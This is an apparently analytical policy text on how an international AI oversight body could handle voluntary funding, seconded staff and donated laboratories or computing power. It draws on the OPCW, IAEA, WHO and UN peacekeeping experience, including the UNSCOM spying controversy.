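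The OPCW has used voluntary contributions for work much closer to assigning blame. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN–OPCW team that identified those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The following June the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to give that task to their own secretariat. Western governments and the European Union have been prominent donors to the OPCW's Trust Fund for Syria Missions, which has helped pay for the organisation's investigations there.

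Russia objected to the mandate, arguing that only the UN Security Council could assign blame and that the vote had in effect rewritten the Chemical Weapons Convention without amending it. It also objected to the methods, saying that the investigators relied on samples and witnesses supplied by Assad's opponents and reached conclusions about places they had not visited.

The secretariat replied that it was carrying out a decision of its members and that its investigators compared witness accounts with laboratory results, images and other evidence. Syria had refused to let the new team in, which largely explains the missing visits. The donors answered that Russia's veto had created the gap they were filling. In November 2019 members voted 106 to 19 for a budget that included money for the team.

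For the OPCW, the vote settled the question of mandate. The dispute about methods depends on the evidence in each case, regardless of who provided the money. These objections don't show that a donor changed a finding. But some donor governments had blamed Assad before the investigators reported, which gave Russia an easy argument against the secretariat. Once members put the team into the regular budget, every state that paid its dues helped fund it, including those that had voted against.

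### The case for voluntary money

Dues can protect a body from its donors, but they also give its members a way to stop its work. If an inspectorate could spend only what members had jointly approved, a state under investigation and its allies could try to end the investigation at every budget vote. Under rules like the IAEA's, a minority could block the money. Evidence such as soil samples or the records of a training run could be lost before members agreed.

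Voluntary money also arrives quickly and can be temporary. After Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW had what its director-general called a historic opportunity to settle old questions about Syria's weapons. *Financial Statements of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025) records that the secretariat would need substantially more resources for the extra missions, as it had when Syria joined in 2013. It would make little sense to raise every member's dues permanently for a job that might last a few years. A rule against gifts would probably have meant fewer missions.

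An AI body could easily need the same freedom. Suppose the example body learns in March that a developer may have hidden a large training run, and checking would cost an unbudgeted €5 million. Three governments offer to pay immediately. Refusing the money might protect the body's reputation for independence, but it would leave a possible violation unexamined until the following year.

Donors choose which emergencies get investigated. Governments will pay to investigate a rival much more readily than to investigate their own companies. Over ten years, an oversight body could conduct every investigation honestly and still scrutinize country B far more closely than country A, because A's allies had more money.

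The OPCW's 2018 process suggests a partial answer. Members first voted on the task, and the money could then come from dues or gifts. An AI body could require that its own staff or a majority of its members open an investigation before anyone offers to fund it. A donor could then not start an investigation by offering money, and because a simple majority would be enough, a minority could not use the budget rules to veto one.

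The body should also have an emergency fund that is not earmarked. WHO's Contingency Fund for Emergencies serves this purpose for disease outbreaks and can often release money within 24 hours, but donors have not kept it full. In May 2026, during an Ebola outbreak, it held less than $20 million against a target of $100 million. A general reserve attracts little attention until it is needed, so an AI body should refill its own from dues and treat any gifts as extra.

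### Terms for an AI body

Pooled funds are the most familiar protection. Donors pay into a common account, and the secretariat allocates the money under rules all members have approved. WHO's core account works this way, but only 14 donors contributed to it in 2022–23. Its thematic funds, which let a donor choose a broad subject and receive reports on it, have done better. Still, they brought in $363 million in 2022–23, less than in the previous two years. Iwunna and colleagues cite interviews with current and former WHO staff who said donors want concrete, measurable outcomes.

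An AI body should expect few gifts to a general fund. It could instead offer perhaps three broad funds, for inspections, test methods and training officials from poorer countries. Donors could choose the fund, but not the country, company or model the body spends the money on. Regular public reports on each fund would meet donors' reasonable demands.

Capping each donor's share limits the damage when a donor leaves. Caps on voluntary contributions are much rarer than ceilings on dues, and a donor set the best-known one for itself. A 2003 American law limited the United States to a third of all contributions to the Global Fund, a health fund. The fund's supporters used the cap to appeal to other donors, since every two dollars from them could release one more from the United States. The cap encouraged other donors to give, but it still allowed one country to supply a third of the money.

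The wording of a cap affects how much money a body can accept. Suppose five governments offer the example body a total of €30 million, in amounts of €15 million, €5 million, €4 million, €3 million and €3 million. If no donor may give more than 20% of the voluntary money, all five must give the same amount, so the body can accept only €3 million from each and must refuse half of the total. If the cap is instead 5% of the €100 million regular budget, the body can accept €5 million from the largest donor and everything the others offer, for a total of €20 million. The second rule is easier to operate because one donor's limit doesn't depend on what the others give.

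The body still needs a cap even if it attracts more donors. WHO had gained more than 40 first-time donors by May 2025, many of them poorer countries, and still had to cut its base budget by a fifth when one large donor left. The body should also count a government and the agencies it controls as one donor. Company money raises further problems, and WHO has separate rules for it.

Donors should not be able to use their gifts to influence findings. The IAEA comes closest to this with its rule that the regular budget must fund inspections, and donors have accepted that rule while continuing to support related research and training. An AI body could allow gifts for inspections in general, but its agreements should bar a donor from naming a target, choosing the inspectors, seeing a draft before other members do or making a payment depend on the result. The agreements should also let the body keep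 the money if the donor dislikes the conclusion, and a donor that refuses these terms may be seeking influence over the findings.

The body should publish every agreement in full, because secret conditions would defeat all of these rules. WHO already publishes an annual list of gifts by fund and contributor, most recently *Voluntary contributions by fund and by contributor, 2025* (2026), and large donors have kept giving despite the publicity. The studies of WHO's funding would have been impossible without such records. But the body should publish the text of each agreement as well as the amounts, since a list of amounts doesn't reveal conditions such as a promise to consult the donor before hiring a project manager.

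Some donors prefer to stay anonymous when they can. Maani, Adrion and Collin (2025), in *Who funds the WHO Foundation?*, examined the disclosures of a legally separate charity that raises money for WHO from companies, individuals and other donors. Of the roughly $83 million it received up to the end of 2023, 48% came from anonymous gifts of more than $100,000, and the anonymous share grew each year. A separate foundation can therefore hide donors even if the body it supports is open about its funding. An AI body should accept nothing from an intermediary that won't name its donors.

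Donors should also pay the full overheads of their projects, including each project's share of accountants, lawyers, managers and office space. WHO's standard overhead charge has long been 13%, with lower rates for some gifts, and in 2021 it had to manage 1,300 separate agreements for voluntary contributions. In May 2026 the EU supported "full cost recovery" at WHO and accepted that member states share responsibility for the balance between flexible and earmarked money, according to *WHA79*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). That is encouraging, but it remains to be seen whether donors will pay the full overheads.

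Administrative costs that donors don't cover can be large enough by themselves to change a body's priorities. Suppose a donor gives the example body €10 million for a project that costs another €2 million to administer, and pays a 7% charge, or €0.7 million, toward that cost. Members' dues cover the remaining €1.3 million. With ten such projects, the body would spend €13 million of dues administering work that donors had chosen, more than its entire €10 million budget for inspection travel, shipping and interpreters.

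## Borrowing staff from governments and companies

A donor that lends staff instead of giving money can avoid most of the conditions a body puts on financial gifts. In a secondment, a government or company lends an employee, usually keeps paying their salary, and takes them back afterwards. Secondments appeal to bodies that can't match AI companies' pay, and the borrowed staff may do excellent work. But they also have a reason to please the lender, which controls much of their career.

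### One loan, step by step

Suppose the example body needs someone to test whether new AI models can break into computer networks, and country A's national AI institute has a suitable engineer.

The institute proposes her. It may be offering its best tester, the one it can most easily spare, or the one it trusts to look out for A's companies. The body selects her, but with only one nominee it can do little more than accept or refuse. The UN borrowed hundreds of people from governments in the 1990s. According to the United Nations (1997), its departments mostly took whomever a government nominated, without independently checking their qualifications or past performance.

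If a government or company keeps paying the staff it lends, it also decides on their raises and can recall them halfway through an investigation. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 51st Meeting* (1997), the head of the UN's staff unions told a budget committee that the loyalties of borrowed staff "would logically lie with those responsible for their remuneration". She added that she didn't doubt the integrity of the people concerned.

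An expert on loan to an oversight body takes orders from her manager there, and her contract can forbid her to take any from the government or company that lent her. This rule is useful, but it only stops explicit instructions, and she already knows which findings would embarrass her home institution.

An expert on loan from country A has to see the body's secret test questions, and perhaps the security weaknesses of a company in country B, to do her job. She could treat every company fairly and still take home information that A's intelligence services would like to have. Cancelling her password when she leaves wouldn't prevent this, because she would remember what she saw.

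A tester on loan from a government institute will eventually go back, and her old managers there will decide whether to promote her. That gives her a reason to please the institute during the loan. If she would rather work for one of the companies she has tested, she has a reason to please that company instead. Many people would resist both temptations, but the oversight body has no good way of knowing in advance who will.

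### Cost-free experts at the IAEA

The IAEA calls a specialist who works there at a member state's expense a cost-free expert. In 2022, voluntary cash from members paid for 35 cost-free experts and 24 junior professional officers in the safeguards programme, according to GAO. Cost-free experts bring skills that the agency lacks or can't afford, and stay for one to seven years. Junior officers are starting international careers and usually stay for two years. Both groups worked on subjects such as training, nuclear fuel production analysis and data evaluation.

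Member states paid for 57 junior officers across the whole IAEA between June 2023 and June 2025. *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) lists the 16 states that have arrangements to send them, none of them African or Latin American: Australia, Austria, Canada, China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Norway, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

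The nationalities of the cost-free experts are harder to establish, because the agency's table of staff by nationality covers only regular posts. The best clue is which countries take on the tasks the safeguards programme wants outside help with. By GAO's count, the United States was working on 105 of these in 2022, France on 29 and China on three. But many of the tasks involved providing equipment or laboratory work rather than supplying people.

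Lending staff also benefits the lender. The IAEA's *Member States Support Programmes*, a page addressed to potential donors, lists developing a state's own skills as one advantage of placing experts in the secretariat. An AI body could legitimately use the same argument to attract good people, but countries that can pay to lend staff would get an additional benefit that poorer ones miss.

The IAEA requires its regular budget to fund inspections, including inspectors' salaries, so donors can't pay for inspectors. Agency officials told GAO that the reason was reliability, since inspections are a core function and a donor can stop giving. The rule also means that no inspector depends on any one government for a salary.

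The drawback is that when members hold down the budget, they also hold down the number of inspectors, however much donors give. The effect can be large in a year of high inflation. The IAEA calculated that its 2023 budget needed a price adjustment of 9.9% to keep its value, and members approved 4.9%. Applied to the safeguards programme's 2022 budget of $160.6 million, that five-point gap is about $8 million, enough to pay for 40 inspectors at an assumed $200,000 each. The agency would have spread the cut more widely, so the actual loss of inspectors was probably smaller, but it could not hire any with the $27.4 million in voluntary cash that safeguards received in 2022.

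In June 2025, 199 of the agency's 1,335 regular professional posts were vacant, up from 144 two years earlier, partly because it had delayed recruitment to save money.

The ban's benefits seem to outweigh its drawbacks, but an AI body shouldn't copy its wording. A nuclear inspector visits a plant, counts containers and takes measurements, so it is fairly clear who is an inspector. Much of an AI inspection would be done on computers in the body's own offices. If only people who visit data centres counted as inspectors, donors could pay for everyone who tests the models and interprets the results. An AI body's ban should cover anyone who chooses a test, interprets a result or drafts a finding.

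### Limits on length of service

Even inspectors whom a body employs directly can have divided loyalties. An inspector who visits the same factories for 20 years may grow too comfortable with the people who run them, and a government whose national holds a senior post for that long may begin to treat the post as its own. The OPCW's seven-year limit on professional staff guards against both problems and gives more countries a turn at filling posts.

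But the seven-year limit on service means the OPCW keeps losing experienced inspectors. With 103 people on its inspection teams, it has to replace about 15 a year, even if nobody leaves early. If inspectors arrive at a steady rate and all stay for the full seven years, they have on average only three and a half years' experience there. The organisation has had to make exceptions and bring back former inspectors, for instance when Syria's sudden accession in 2013 created work that few newcomers could do.

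The IAEA also rotates staff, but less strictly. In June 2025 it had 1,136 regular professional staff. It expected 360 of them to leave over the next seven years because they would reach retirement age or were already on a final contract, whereas a strict seven-year limit would remove all 1,136.

Rigid limits can also create the dependence they are meant to prevent. GAO described an expert in analysing environmental samples whom the IAEA would not hire because he was over its retirement age. The United States instead hired him as a part-time consultant to the agency, so the IAEA kept his skills while a member state paid him.

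Losing people who run tests hurts an AI body less than losing those who deal with hostile governments and decide what counts as a violation, because testers' knowledge goes out of date quickly anyway. For the second group, rotating assignments might be a better protection than turnover, so that nobody leads inspections of the same company for more than about three years.

### Free officers in UN peacekeeping

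UN peacekeeping grew quickly after the Cold War, but members did not pay for enough headquarters staff to run it. Governments filled the gap by lending military officers, whom the UN called "gratis personnel". By October 1996, 141 of them worked in peacekeeping, 124 at headquarters and 17 in the field. Pakistan's delegate, using a slightly different count, complained that 125 of the peacekeeping department's 143 military officers were on loan.

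No single country dominated the lending of staff to UN peacekeeping headquarters. The United Nations' *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997) shows that 134 people lent by 31 countries were working there at the time. The United States had lent 13, France and Italy ten each, and Canada nine. Even so, about 80% of staff lent free of charge across the UN came from developed countries.

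The officers also cost the UN money. Governments paid about $12.5 million a year in salaries for the 124 at headquarters. The UN spent about a third of that amount on their desks, computers, travel and support, including the one-off costs of setting up their offices.

Poorer countries objected strongly in a UN debate (United Nations, 1997). Tanzania, speaking for China and the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, said that only a government able to maintain an officer in New York could lend one. Only one of the 63 people on loan to the UN's war crimes tribunals came from the bloc's 132 members. Some of these countries had sent peacekeeping troops and were still waiting for the UN to reimburse them, so they disliked the implication that they had nobody capable of military planning. Tanzania also said that borrowed staff got preference for permanent jobs.

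Cuba went further and accused some governments of lending staff to infiltrate the secretariat and obtain sensitive information, but it offered no example in that debate. The Philippines' complaint was easier to check. It said that when the secretariat asked some governments to suggest candidates for vacant UN posts, they replied that they would prefer to lend someone. Some governments that owed the UN money had also been lending it staff.

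The lenders had a reasonable defence. The United States argued that ordinary recruitment would have been too slow and could have endangered missions. The European Union credited borrowed lawyers and investigators with much of what the tribunals' prosecutors had achieved. Turkey pointed out that more than a million soldiers had served as peacekeepers while paid by their own governments, and asked why a few officers at headquarters should be trusted less.

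Turkey's comparison is good but limited, because soldiers in the field mostly carry out a plan. Officers at headquarters write the plan, advise on which countries' troops to use and see confidential reports from every side. A biased officer could do more harm there, and other governments would find the bias harder to notice.

In September 1997 the General Assembly decided that the UN should not seek free staff to save money. The United Nations' *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997) sets out the two exceptions, which let the UN borrow people for a limited time if it lacked a very specialised skill or urgently needed help with a new task while members decided how to pay for it. By November the number of staff on loan under the disputed arrangements had fallen to 204, of whom 130 were in peacekeeping. The Secretary-General warned that removing them all at once would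 seriously jeopardise the peacekeeping department's work, and proposed to finish phasing them out by the end of 1999.

The department then moved faster. In April 1998 its head, Bernard Miyet, said he would try to end the loans that year and open 106 posts to candidates from every country, according to the United Nations (1998). The United States warned against haste. The change was only partial. According to a United Nations meeting record, the secretariat told the budget committee that about 36 of the new posts would go to serving military or police officers. These officers would have UN contracts, but most would presumably return to their national forces.

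The staff loans ended on schedule, and the early reports were mixed. According to a United Nations (1999) summary, Nepal's delegate was satisfied in March 1999 that the department's efficiency had not been "palpably impaired". Another United Nations document records that a budget advisory committee noted that the remaining officers were thinly spread across several small units.

Then demand rose sharply, with large new missions in Kosovo, East Timor, Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A panel chaired by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi reported on peacekeeping in August 2000 (United Nations, 2000). It found 32 military officers at headquarters supporting 27,365 troops in the field, and observed that no national government would attempt this. The panel wrote that staff capacity takes a long time to rebuild, as the department had "painfully learned in the past two years".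 The headquarters costs in the panel's budget figures include an estimate of what free staff would have cost if the UN had paid for them.

| Year from July | Peacekeeping budget | Headquarters support |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | $912 million | $52.8 million |
| 1998–99 | $813 million | $41.0 million |
| 1999–2000 | $1,417 million | $41.7 million |
| 2000–01 (estimate) | $2,582 million | $50.2 million |

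In the year when most of the free officers left, support fell by 22% while the peacekeeping budget fell by 11%, so members did not fully replace those officers. But the larger cause of the shortage in 2000 was that the peacekeeping budget then more than tripled in two years, and even the 1997–98 level of support would have been far too little. The panel also criticised members for making the department justify seven of every eight posts again each year, which made it hard to plan or to keep good people.

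By then the UN was also wary of offers it could have used. In 1999 a few governments offered civilian specialists for Kosovo and East Timor, some at no charge. The secretariat did not take full advantage of these offers, partly because the missions would have had too many people from a few countries. Several months later, about half of the specialist civilian posts in the new missions were vacant. People in Kosovo needed a working local government, and the vacancies were probably a bigger problem for them than an uneven mix of nationalities would have been.

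### Weapons inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) is the most serious case of borrowed staff going wrong in an inspectorate. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Hardly anyone outside governments knew how to do this, so governments lent it experts. In October 1996, UNSCOM had 112 people on loan from 16 states.

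UNSCOM's borrowed staff were good at the job. The commission supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons, and its inquiries into imported material for growing bacteria helped force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had made biological weapons.

UNSCOM also needed to find out how Iraq was hiding documents and equipment. From the mid-1990s some of its teams carried equipment to record Iraqi communications. UNSCOM's leaders had approved this, but they depended on national intelligence agencies to supply equipment and interpret the recordings. In January 1999 American officials told The New York Times that American spies had worked under cover on the inspection teams. In March The Washington Post reported that the United States had also used UNSCOM's remote monitoring system to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without UNSCOM's knowledge.

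Those involved disagree about the rest. The American government maintained that its intelligence work had supported the inspections. Scott Ritter, a former American marine who resigned as an UNSCOM inspector in 1998, said that the United States had taken over the eavesdropping for its own purposes. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM from 1997, denied that it had spied for anyone. His predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, said in 2002 that the United States and other governments had pressed inspectors to collect information outside their mandate, including on Saddam Hussein's movements. Accounts also differ on whether such information helped the United States and Britain choose targets when they bombed Iraq in December 1998.

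UNSCOM's inspectors left just before that bombing and never returned. The bombing and the long dispute over sanctions were reason enough for Iraq to keep them out. But the spying reports made UNSCOM much harder to defend, even for governments that wanted inspections to continue.

Borrowed staff were only part of the problem. UNSCOM also borrowed eavesdropping equipment and relied on the lenders to interpret the recordings, so it could not easily tell what else the lenders were learning. Permanent employees using the same equipment might not have known either. But staff loans made it easy for an intelligence agency to place its own people on a team, and UNSCOM could not easily refuse them when it had no experts of its own.

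In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The Council told UNMOVIC to treat its staff as international civil servants, bound by the UN Charter's ban on outside instructions, and to recruit them from as many countries as possible. UNMOVIC employed them itself and paid them from Iraqi oil revenue. Its head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but insisted that the inspectors should give the agencies no information in return.

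Blix had more than two years to recruit and train people, because Iraq did not admit his teams until November 2002. Most new inspectorates will lack that advantage. Many of his recruits kept their ordinary jobs until he called them. In less than four months they carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States, which had been certain that the weapons existed, invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles either.

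UNMOVIC reported what it saw despite heavy pressure from its most powerful member. This is encouraging, but it is one short case, and Blix's stubbornness and his rule on intelligence may have mattered as much as the employment contracts. UNMOVIC also lost expertise under the new arrangement, because some UNSCOM veterans who knew the Iraqi officials and their methods did not return.

### Staff from companies

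Borrowing staff from a company creates an extra difficulty, because the company competes with others under inspection. If an engineer from one AI developer inspects her own employer, she may be too lenient. If she inspects a rival, she may learn how its unreleased model works. Keeping her away from both leaves her little to inspect. An AI body should probably use company employees only to train its staff and to help write test methods, where other companies and outside scientists can check their suggestions.

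The European Commission, which proposes and enforces European Union law, borrows many people under detailed rules. Its seconded national experts normally come from public administrations or international organisations, and taking someone from a private company requires an exception. The employer keeps paying the expert's salary, and the Commission usually adds an allowance for living away from home. A secondment lasts from six months to four years, or six years in exceptional cases. The experts must act only in the Commission's interest, and they may not manage its departments or commit it to anything on their own.

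These are sensible limits, but they suit an organisation with tens of thousands of permanent staff who can supervise the borrowed ones. In a body with 200 staff, a borrowed specialist might be the only person who understands the test.

For two years after leaving, the Commission's own officials must report any new work they intend to take up. The Commission can forbid the work or attach conditions if it relates to what they did in their last three years of service and could conflict with the Commission's interests. For 12 months, former senior officials may not, in principle, lobby their old colleagues on matters they used to handle.

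The Commission prefers placing conditions on officials' moves to new employers over banning them, but conditions are hard to enforce. An official might promise not to discuss certain files with a new employer, but nobody from the Commission would be there to check. In 2022 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, urged the Commission to forbid more moves where conditions would not work. An AI body would be even less able to check, because its former inspectors would move to companies around the world.

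There is an argument for letting people move freely between the body and industry. Specialists who move between the two bring current knowledge into the body and take an understanding of its rules back to industry. A strict ban also selects for people no company wants to hire. The answer is to restrict only the moves that cause trouble, such as an inspector joining a company while its case is still open.

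### Terms for AI specialists

An AI oversight body will have to borrow some staff, at least in its first years. Five conditions would reduce the risk of capture. All of them make recruitment harder, especially for company engineers, who would be much harder to recruit under these conditions than staff from national institutes or universities.

**Open selection.** The body should publish every vacancy, accept applications from anyone and interview at least three candidates, even when a government offers to lend someone at no charge. The United States objected to this process at the UN because it takes months. The Brahimi panel suggested keeping a roster of civilian specialists whom the UN had already interviewed and cleared. An AI body could do the same, but it would need to update the roster constantly because good AI engineers change jobs so often. It should also have money to sponsor candidates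 from poorer countries. The UN had such a fund for military officers, but by October 1996 the fund had paid for only four people.

The lender should pay the body, which should pay the specialist on its own salary scale. This would prevent the lender from using bonuses during the loan to reward an employee for helping it. How much pay specialists lose depends on where they come from. An engineer who earns, say, €600,000 a year at a company and €200,000 at the body would give up €800,000 over two years, while many government specialists would give up little or nothing. The body could make up the difference for a few people it badly needs, but if the company did so, paying through the body would achieve nothing.

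This condition does not address promotion after the loan. The UN's practice of sending the Turkish government a yearly evaluation of each Turkish officer offers a partial answer. If a lender agrees in advance to base its own appraisal on the body's evaluation, the specialist has a reason to do the body's work well.

**No work on the home state or employer.** This is the most important condition. It is also the most awkward, because the countries with the most AI specialists also have the most companies to inspect. Suppose the example body borrows 20 specialists, ten of them from country A, and A's companies account for 60% of inspections. Those ten can take part in only 40% of inspections, so the body loses 30% of its borrowed inspection time. If it accepts no more than five people from any one country, the loss from excluding A's nationals falls to 15%. Specialists from A could still answer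 colleagues' questions about A's companies if someone records their answers.

A permanent employee should lead every inspection, and no team should have more than one borrowed member from the same country or employer. Two people from different countries should interpret each important result separately before comparing answers. These rules require more staff and make scheduling harder. Mixing nationalities would also not have saved UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspectorate in Iraq, whose staff came from many countries. The body therefore also has to control the equipment and log who opens which files, so that borrowed specialists see only what their current job requires.

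The body could require that, for a year after they return, seconded government staff do no work on companies they have inspected. A total ban on returning to the lender would end most secondments, because the right to return is what makes people willing to come. Permanent inspectors who want to join a company they have inspected should also wait a year, with pay. A year would be a short wait for a nuclear engineer, but secrets about an AI model often lose much of their value in that time.

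Even a paid year before returning to industry will put people off. If the company engineer takes a permanent job at the body, leaves after two years and then spends that year on €200,000, they give up €1.2 million in total instead of €800,000. The body could reduce this by letting people teach or do academic research during the year.

Even with these conditions in place, the body has to limit how many people it borrows. The advisory committee that examined the use of staff lent to the UN for free in 1997 suggested limiting their share of any one unit. The European Union opposed the idea because some units, including UNSCOM, depended almost completely on such staff, but that dependence now seems more like a reason for a limit. For the example body, 20 of its 60 specialists seems a reasonable maximum. If the largest lender recalled all five of its people during a dispute, 55 specialists would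 remain.

The limit will hold only if members pay for permanent staff to replace the borrowed ones. The UN's members ended the loans of staff without fully funding replacements, which weakened the missions of 1999 and 2000. An AI body could avoid this by approving a permanent post whenever it borrows a specialist for work that will continue, and by hiring the successor six months before the specialist leaves. With 20 people on two-year loans, ten would leave each year. If all ten needed a successor at €200,000 a year, the overlap would cost €1 million a year.

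## Using donated laboratories, instruments and computing power

Donated equipment poses different risks from borrowed staff, who may want to please their employers. The donor of a measuring instrument may know how to make it misread, and the owner of a laboratory or data centre can cut off access for the body that relies on it. The IAEA and the OPCW have long worked with equipment and laboratories that their members supply. Their methods are relevant to AI oversight because computing power would be the most useful donation to an AI body, and the most likely donors are companies it would inspect.

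### From a list of needs to a working instrument

Around 2008 the IAEA said it couldn't afford to develop its inspectors' instruments alone. This was partly its members' choice. According to GAO, they see the agency as an inspection organisation, not a research one, so they do the research in their own laboratories. They pass on the results through Member State Support Programmes, which give the agency's safeguards department cash, goods and services. The United States set up the first programme in 1977. By January 2024, 23 countries and the European Commission had one.

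The process starts with a list of needs that the agency publishes every two years. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* set out 26 plans, on subjects from seals to satellite images. It put the department's unfunded work at €69.1 million for the two years, up from €45.7 million in 2018–19. Staff turn each plan into specific tasks and send them to the support programmes, which can decline, since they make no annual commitments to the IAEA. When a government accepts a task, it and the IAEA each name someone to oversee it, and the two agree on a plan and review progress. A shared database shows who is working on each task. In 2022 it held 410 tasks, about a quarter of which involved the United States.

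The process can be slow. In 2007 the agency proposed a device that would check cylinders of uranium without an inspector present. Two US national laboratories, Pacific Northwest and Los Alamos, used American funding to work out how to analyse the measurements. After seeing their results, the agency formally asked the US support programme for a prototype in 2013. Pacific Northwest delivered it in February 2022, 15 years after the proposal.

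A prototype then needs testing in a real nuclear facility, and states provide access to one too. One recent success was the first field test of a robot that moves across the surface of a storage pool to check the spent fuel below.

The uranium device also shows how a donor can shape an inspectorate's equipment without attaching conditions. The agency made its formal request only after American laboratories had shown what they could do. GAO reports that officials decide which countries to ask based on what they know of each one's interests and resources. That is a sensible way to get help, but a need that interests no donor may go unmet for years.

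The American figures for 2022 show how much of this support lies outside the agency's budget.

| American support in 2022 | Amount | Who decides how to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Dues to the IAEA's regular budget | $105 million | All members together |
| Direct support for safeguards | $31 million ($17.6 million in cash, the rest in kind) | The agency makes requests; the United States accepts or declines |
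| Indirect support for safeguards | Over $103 million | The United States |

The dues pay for the whole agency, not just safeguards. The indirect support includes about $36 million for research, as well as training for other countries and advice to companies that design reactors. The United States gave nearly two-thirds of the voluntary cash that safeguards received. GAO could not calculate the American share of in-kind gifts because the agency doesn't track their value. An AI body should record a market price for every donated service, or its members will not know how much they would need to replace if donations stopped.

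### Does the support save inspectors' time?

Supporters of donated technology often expect it to let a fixed number of inspectors do more. A regression analysis published in 2024 tested this with the IAEA's annual figures from 1980 to 2022. It estimated how the number of days inspectors spent at facilities changed with extrabudgetary spending, the number of instruments sending data to headquarters, and the use of "integrated safeguards". Under integrated safeguards, the agency inspects less often in countries where it has concluded that all nuclear material is in peaceful use. The analysis also accounted for growth in the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities.

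Extrabudgetary spending had no significant effect on inspection days. Each additional country under integrated safeguards was associated with about 176 fewer inspection days a year. Remote data, which should reduce the need for visits, was associated with slightly more inspection days.

This is weak evidence that the gifts were wasted. The analysis had only 43 years of data, and most of the factors rose together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The estimate for integrated safeguards looks too large, because 176 days for each of the 69 countries involved in 2022 comes to more than 12,000 days, while inspectors spent only about 15,000 days in the field in 2021. The analysis also compared spending with inspections in the same year, although an instrument can take 15 years to develop. A better instrument might also let an inspector find more in a day without reducing the number of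 days. Still, these figures don't support holding down members' dues in the expectation that donated technology will make up the difference.

### Following a chemical sample

The OPCW gets reliable results from laboratories it doesn't control. Its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries. Most belong to armed forces or defence research institutes. China, Russia and the United States have two each, and Iran has one. Any of these governments might want a particular result, so under the rules no single laboratory can decide a case.

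The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the basic procedure for sampling. Staff of the inspected site usually take the sample while inspectors watch. The inspected state may keep a portion, which would help it challenge a result. Inspectors analyse the sample on the spot if they can. If they need outside analysis, the director-general must choose at least two designated laboratories to do it. The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, a poster from about 2014, describes dividing the sample into eight portions, with one for the inspected state, two for analysis on site and five in reserve for outside laboratories.

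In 2003 the OPCW used British money to rehearse a sample's whole journey. According to its *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003), a laboratory in Singapore prepared an organic liquid containing a chemical that the Convention controls. The team leader divided the liquid into vials, sealed them and sent them to the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands. Staff there checked the seals and weights of five vials and put two into secure storage.

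They packed each of the other three with two vials that they had prepared while the sample was travelling. One was a control, containing a known chemical at a known concentration. The other was a blank, a similar liquid with no controlled chemical in it. The three vials in each set looked the same, so a laboratory that wanted to hide or invent a result would not know which one held the real sample.

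The three sets of samples went to laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States, which had 14 days to report. All three laboratories identified the chemical in the control and reported nothing in the blank. They also found the same controlled chemical in the real sample, but one laboratory reported a second chemical there after greatly concentrating the liquid. Good laboratories can therefore disagree, so the OPCW needs its own chemists to compare their methods and interpret the differences.

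A 2025 case shows what this procedure can't do. Ukrainian investigators collected seven samples after a drone came down near a Ukrainian observation post, and Ukraine gave them to the OPCW. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025), the team checked the Ukrainian seals and added its own, and Ukrainian observers watched the unpacking in the Netherlands. Two laboratories separately found the riot control agent CS in two grenades and in soil and plants beside them.

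The matching results make a laboratory error unlikely, but they don't show how the grenades got there. To establish that, the team relied on videos, documents and witnesses from Ukraine, one side in the war. It judged the records consistent and the chain of custody intact, but dividing a sample between laboratories doesn't protect against anything that happened to it beforehand.

### Staying on the list

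A designated laboratory normally has to take a proficiency test at least once a year. Its last three grades must be three As, or two As and a B. Four of the 29 laboratories were suspended in March 2026, and the four with recent grades below B were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. A suspended laboratory can't receive real samples, so failing has consequences even for countries that support the organisation.

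After the 2003 exercise, the OPCW recommended putting unmarked controls and blanks into the proficiency tests as well. Conference slides by Atas describe tests in which each laboratory receives two sets, each with a sample, a control and a blank. The tests check whether a laboratory can tell if a chemical is present, but OPCW (2024) notes that they don't require it to measure how much.

Laboratories that rely on the same reference data can also make the same mistake. The OPCW maintains a reference database of about 5,000 chemicals, built partly from the designated laboratories' own data. If a substance is missing from it, two laboratories that rely on it could both fail to identify the substance, and their agreement would be misleading.

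The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* states that the organisation doesn't disclose which laboratories work on a case. This secrecy protects the laboratories from pressure, but it stops outsiders from checking whether one belonged to a government with an interest in the result. An AI body could name its suppliers once a case is closed.

The IAEA's own laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, analyses nearly all the samples of nuclear material that inspectors bring back, but most environmental samples, which can contain traces of undeclared activity, go to members' laboratories. According to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL)*, an undated and probably old account, Seibersdorf could handle at most a fifth of the environmental samples. The network then had 25 laboratories in 12 countries and the European Commission, and it had barely grown while the number of samples doubled to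 about 600 a year.

Doing the analysis in-house avoids dependence on a member's laboratory, but the body must then pay for all of it. Seibersdorf's electricity costs, for example, more than doubled in 2022. The OPCW's approach is cheaper, and it suggests that an AI body with a modest data centre of its own could supervise a large network of outside ones, as long as its staff could prepare blind tests and judge the results.

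### Checking the instruments

An inspectorate using a donated instrument needs to know that the donor hasn't tampered with it, and the inspected state needs to know that the instrument collects only what the inspection requires.

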